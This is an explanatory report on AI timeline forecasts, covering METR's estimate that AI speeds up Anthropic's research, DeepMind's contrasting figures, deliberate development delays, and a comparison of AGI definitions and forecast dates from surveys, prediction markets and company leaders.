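Speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If additional chips normally provide half of the growth in effective compute, and AI doesn't affect that half, methods must improve 2.4 times as fast for the total to reach 1.7. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, so their work must have sped up by more than 2.4 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them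 about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model. Infobae notes that METR considered these quick polls very weak evidence.

To forecast from the 1.7 estimate, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. These runs reached SAR very soon. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. The model needs estimates from more dates, because a single estimate of today's speed gives little information about how fast the speed is changing.

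Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion because Anthropic cut METR's report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check but said that the full account was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

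METR has some independence from AI companies. It takes no payment from them, though it accepts free use of their models, and it has contradicted Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But METR depends on companies for access, and admits that it could lose some access by criticising redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

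I think the acceleration is probably real and the factor of two is a rough central guess. Benchmarks measure tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest, and the period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind's own assessment, published in October with the safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon, found no significant overall speed-up in the company's AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the evidence in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's edits. Staff handed 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had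 gone wrong. DeepMind also surveyed senior staff, but the survey covered only twelve people.

The figures conflict with METR's less than the headlines suggest. DeepMind's index of 92 tests grew about 30% faster after 1 April 2026, by 0.118 points a month compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, so ordinary variation could have produced it. But a few months of data can't rule out a real 1.3-fold speed-up, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

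Mathur reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* at the end of November that AI's part in developing its successors was driving the recent leap in Google's models. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 by then. However, Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he gave no details of how this worked and did not give it all the credit. He attributed much of the improvement to investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change.

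Both accounts could be true. AI can contribute to every new model without measurably speeding up the company's overall progress, and the effect may have grown since the October report. But the interview contains no measurement, and Google was trying to show investors that its spending was paying off. Until DeepMind publishes newer figures, a forecaster shouldn't assume that every leading company has sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has.

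### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also choose to put in less effort. In September, Dario Amodei asked the industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

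The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods for the next run and can use the idle chips for experiments. Other companies also don't have to wait, so if one of them would have reached the dangerous capability first, Anthropic's delay doesn't change when that happens.

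The 14-day wait has a small effect for a similar reason, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 1.9 times as fast. By waiting two weeks, the company loses 14 × 0.2, or 2.8 days of progress at the pace without AI. At the new pace, it can make that up in a day and a half. The loss would be much larger if each new model were a big improvement on the last.

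A slowdown could last for years if it included every leading company and limited research as well as large training runs. Lifland and colleagues leave this out of their forecasts, which assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If a forecaster sees a 25% chance of a two-year international pause before human-level AI arrives, the average delay is six months, even though there is a 75% chance of no delay.

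## The dates forecasters give now for each threshold

Estimates published in 2026 for the arrival of AGI or human-level AI range from the present to 2098. Forecasters have very different machines in mind and attach different conditions to their dates.

### The definitions, from least to most demanding

Metaculus, which anyone can join, has two long-running questions about AGI, and both consist of practical tests. The easier one is about what the site now calls a "weakly general" system. In the early wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single program had to do four things that a typical college graduate could do easily:

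- pass a typed Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, part of a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

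The rules also require that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Data from the public internet probably includes more, so a model trained on it could far exceed the ability this threshold requires and still not qualify under the rules.

The harder question is about a "general" system. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the rival site Manifold, lists the tests the system must pass. It must pass as human in a two-hour conversation, using text, pictures and sound, with judges who are trying to expose it. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems. It must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. Because of the robot test, the question could stay open for years after AI matches people at all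 intellectual work.

The AI Futures Project uses three thresholds. An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's programmers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can replace even the best human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and Lifland and colleagues describe it as able to automate all white-collar work.

Other forecasters define the threshold by the share of jobs AI could do. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil set a stricter threshold of 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely.

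The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system on sale to customers that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, judged by how people performed in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panel members forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, which could be years after it first did.

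AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers use the highest thresholds. They define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the same for every occupation. Both include physical work, and both are met once machines can do the work, even if nobody employs them.

Few of these forecasters publish 10% and 90% dates, so the table gives the percentage beside each early and late date.

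| Threshold | Forecaster and date of forecast | Early date | Median date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Metaculus, between July and October 2026 | September 2026 (25%) | September 2027 | November 2029 (75%) |
| General AGI | Metaculus, between July and October 2026 | March 2028 (25%) | November 2030 | October 2036 (75%) |
| Automated Coder | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | – | 2027 or earlier, implied by SAR | – |
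| SAR | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | – | 2027 | – |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, undated | 2027 (25%) | 2034 | 2045 (75%) |
| 99% of remote jobs | Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, 2023 | – | 2027, 2036 and 2063 | – |
| The panel's AGI, if before 2100 | Experts, April–May 2026 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |
| The panel's AGI, if before 2100 | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | – | 2047 | – |
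| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – |
| HLMI (every task) | 2,778 researchers, 2023 | 2027 (10%) | 2047 | – |
| HLMI (every task) | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | – | 2042 | – |
| Every occupation | 2,778 researchers, 2023 | 2037 (10%) | 2116 | – |
| Every occupation | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | – | 2098 | – |

The order is rough because a threshold can be stricter than another in some ways and looser in others. For example, TED-AI needs more skill than the panel's AGI but doesn't have to be affordable or on sale.

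Lifland and colleagues used several methods to arrive at 2027 for SAR. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's finding about Anthropic, has a median of February 2027. The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic.

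The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between the last two dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions, but it puts the experts' overall median about seven years after 2050.

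Metaculus's forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. Its forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI. Added to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AGI, which must be able to assemble a model car. Adding two medians doesn't necessarily give the median date for superintelligence, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AGI. Even so, each date is best read as a forecast of when the specific criteria in its question will be met.

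### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and Katja Grace and her colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In the combined forecast, machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but don't reach a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. The 2016 survey had a similar puzzling gap between tasks and occupations.

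These two answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. If anything, machines should be able to do every occupation first, since some tasks aren't part of any job. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI.

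Nobody has explained the gap. Before answering the occupation question, respondents considered several specific jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to obstacles. They may also have thought of a list of tests when they read "every task", but of surgeons and teachers when they read "every occupation".

The way a survey combines answers can make such a difference look larger. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents to the HLMI question for the years by which the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from a typical researcher's own median. If 40% of the respondents see almost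 no chance of arrival within a century, the average can reach 50% in that time only when the other 60% are about 83% sure (50 ÷ 60), which could be decades after they pass 50% themselves. The 10% dates for the two questions, 2027 and 2037, are much closer together.

Asking forecasters for years instead of probabilities can change the date they give. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects like this can shift the date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

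AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges the two questions into one about automating all tasks or occupations. With the questions merged, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. About a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 1% or less by 2048. These figures reflect the researchers' beliefs more fairly than 2047 alone, but 2047, the date for tasks, gets most of the publicity. VentureBeat, for example, put a 50% chance within 20 years in its headline.

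AI Impacts ran a newer edition of the survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median date was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The gap between the two dates has therefore shrunk from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but it is still far larger than the change in either date that most years' AI news would justify.

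The new survey was already out of date when it appeared, because its respondents answered before AI reached a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad and before it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem that Todd lists for September 2026. Only about 10% of the 19,874 invited researchers replied. AI Impacts also thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew its invitation list from.

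Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a much smaller but more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031.

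Fifty-two percent of the same researchers said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since about 66% thought it was already here or at most five years away, at least 18% must have held both views. A forecaster can hold both if she thinks the breakthrough will come quickly. With 103 respondents, the percentages could be off by ten points.

### What company leaders expect

Most leaders of AI companies who name a date expect AGI before 2030 or think it has already arrived. Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it was probably five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In October 2026 he moved his estimate up to 2028 or 2029. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to TechCrunch. That goal resembles SAR, but a legitimate researcher need not be better than the best humans.

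Anthropic has given the most specific forecast. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Dario Amodei had described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work by itself for days or weeks on anything a person can do with a computer. A company could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

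*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025 at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this into a testable prediction. Powerful AI should be able to do AI research without human help at least as fast as people do. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work at most companies in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Anthropic's prediction was wrong. The analysis put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

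To find out sooner, Redwood Research worked backwards from a hypothetical arrival in March 2027 to what should happen first.

- By June 2026, AI would complete most engineering tasks that take an AI company's employees two weeks.
- By September, it would complete most of those that take many months, and research engineers would be about five times as fast as without AI.
- By December, it would do virtually all research engineering by itself.

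Progress is well behind this schedule. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Someone new to the company's projects would need longer for the same tasks, but not months. Anthropic's employees report speed-ups as large as the schedule requires, but METR found that AI there still worked mainly as an assistant. Reaching powerful AI by March 2027 would now require a sudden jump in progress.

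The sceptical forecast was also too slow. It extended METR's trend to predict a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured over 17 hours for a model released in April. Progress so far has been somewhere between what Anthropic and its critic predicted.

Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, but Redwood Research judged that this had not happened. At his company, Anthropic, the share was just over 80% in May 2026. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders were right about the direction and somewhat early on the date.

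### Where the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from

In the spring of 2026 the panel's experts gave 2050 for AGI. In November the AI Futures forecasters gave 2027 for SAR. The forecasts differ in threshold, polling date and who made them, and the forecasters also disagree about the world. Comparing pairs of forecasts that differ in only one of these respects gives an idea of how much each contributes to the gap.

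On Metaculus, the median date for general AGI is a little over three years later than the one for weak AGI. The gap can be larger between forecasts of what AI could do and forecasts of what it will be used to do. Alexander's median for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, but he gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that. His median for AI doing half of those jobs would probably fall in the 2040s.

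The different thresholds explain only part of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. SAR only has to replace the researchers at one company, whereas the panel's AGI has to outperform professionals in every office job. But AI Futures forecasters also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, and TED-AI has to beat the top experts, not just the 90th percentile. The panel's definition also requires a price limit, public sale and agreement among the panel's members. Agreement might take years, given how experts have argued over GPT-6 Astra, but these extra conditions are unlikely to add twenty years.

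Forecasts moved quickly during the six months between the two polls. thezvi reports that Eli Lifland's median for SAR was about 2030 before METR's report on Anthropic and 2027 after it. Anthony (2020) opened Metaculus's general AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, before GPT-3 existed. Its median moved only from June 2033 in October 2025 to February 2033 in June 2026, but within another four months it had moved to November 2030. The middle half of the distribution also narrowed, from almost 17 years in October 2025 to about eight and a half.

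If the panel's median had moved by as many years as Metaculus's did after June, it would now be about 2048. If the time left until the panel's date had shrunk by the same proportion as Metaculus's, a little over a third, the median would be about 2041. The second figure is probably too early, because the panel has been slow to change its mind. In the spring, 264 of its experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, as they had nine months earlier. The experts' average had risen by only 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.4. The polling date could therefore account for two to nine years of the 23-year gap, and probably for fewer than nine.

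Forecast dates depend partly on who answers. Several groups on the panel answered the same questions in the same weeks, so their answers can be compared directly. When asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates span nine years, even though METR's test leaves little room for different readings. For AGI, the experts and superforecasters were only three years apart.

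People who publish timelines for a living may be a more unusual group than any of these. Mother Jones points out that the researchers giving the most alarming forecasts belong to a small community, in which Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Someone who expects AI soon has more reason to take up forecasting it, and colleagues who discuss their estimates every week don't produce independent ones. The surveys, by contrast, miss many of the people who have used unreleased models.

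Some forecasters disagree about the world itself, even when they answer the same question at the same time. In a 2023 discussion about automating remote jobs, Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. They used the same definition and had heard each other's arguments. In 2025, Erdil gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work, about 18 years earlier than his 2023 date. Cotra now says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Their dates have moved closer to Kokotajlo's, but the evidence from the first two years after the discussion didn't make the three agree.

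Anthropic and its critic at Redwood Research were similarly far apart in 2025. Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6% and took Anthropic to mean roughly 50%. Other forecasts differ only slightly. AI Futures put the chance of SAR in 2027 just above 50%, and thezvi put it just below.

Much of this disagreement is about how soon and how much AI will speed up its own development. The Redwood analysis argued that AI can make engineers much faster before it greatly changes the pace of AI progress, so a large acceleration would come only at a higher level of ability. It also estimated that advances large enough to break the trend come about once a decade. The AI Futures forecasters think METR's report shows that the acceleration has already begun. Alexander calls this question one of the largest gaps in his forecast. Nobody has seen a field with far more AI researchers than its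 compute can support, so it is unclear whether progress there would stall for lack of compute or become extremely fast.

He also gives reasons why AI might fall short in ordinary jobs. There is less training data from the best workers than from average ones, so matching the best could be much harder. Notes that a model writes for itself may be a poor substitute for lasting memory. A shortage of compute, which he expects around 2028, could also hold back methods more than people assume. These doubts hardly affect the date for an Automated Coder, but they could add many years to the date for any threshold that covers every occupation.

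On the ten-point scale, the panel's experts gave an average 24% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as agriculture did, and another 11% that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance they gave to AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, many of the experts seem to think AI could transform the world before it can outperform professionals in every office job, or at least before most of the panel agrees that it can.
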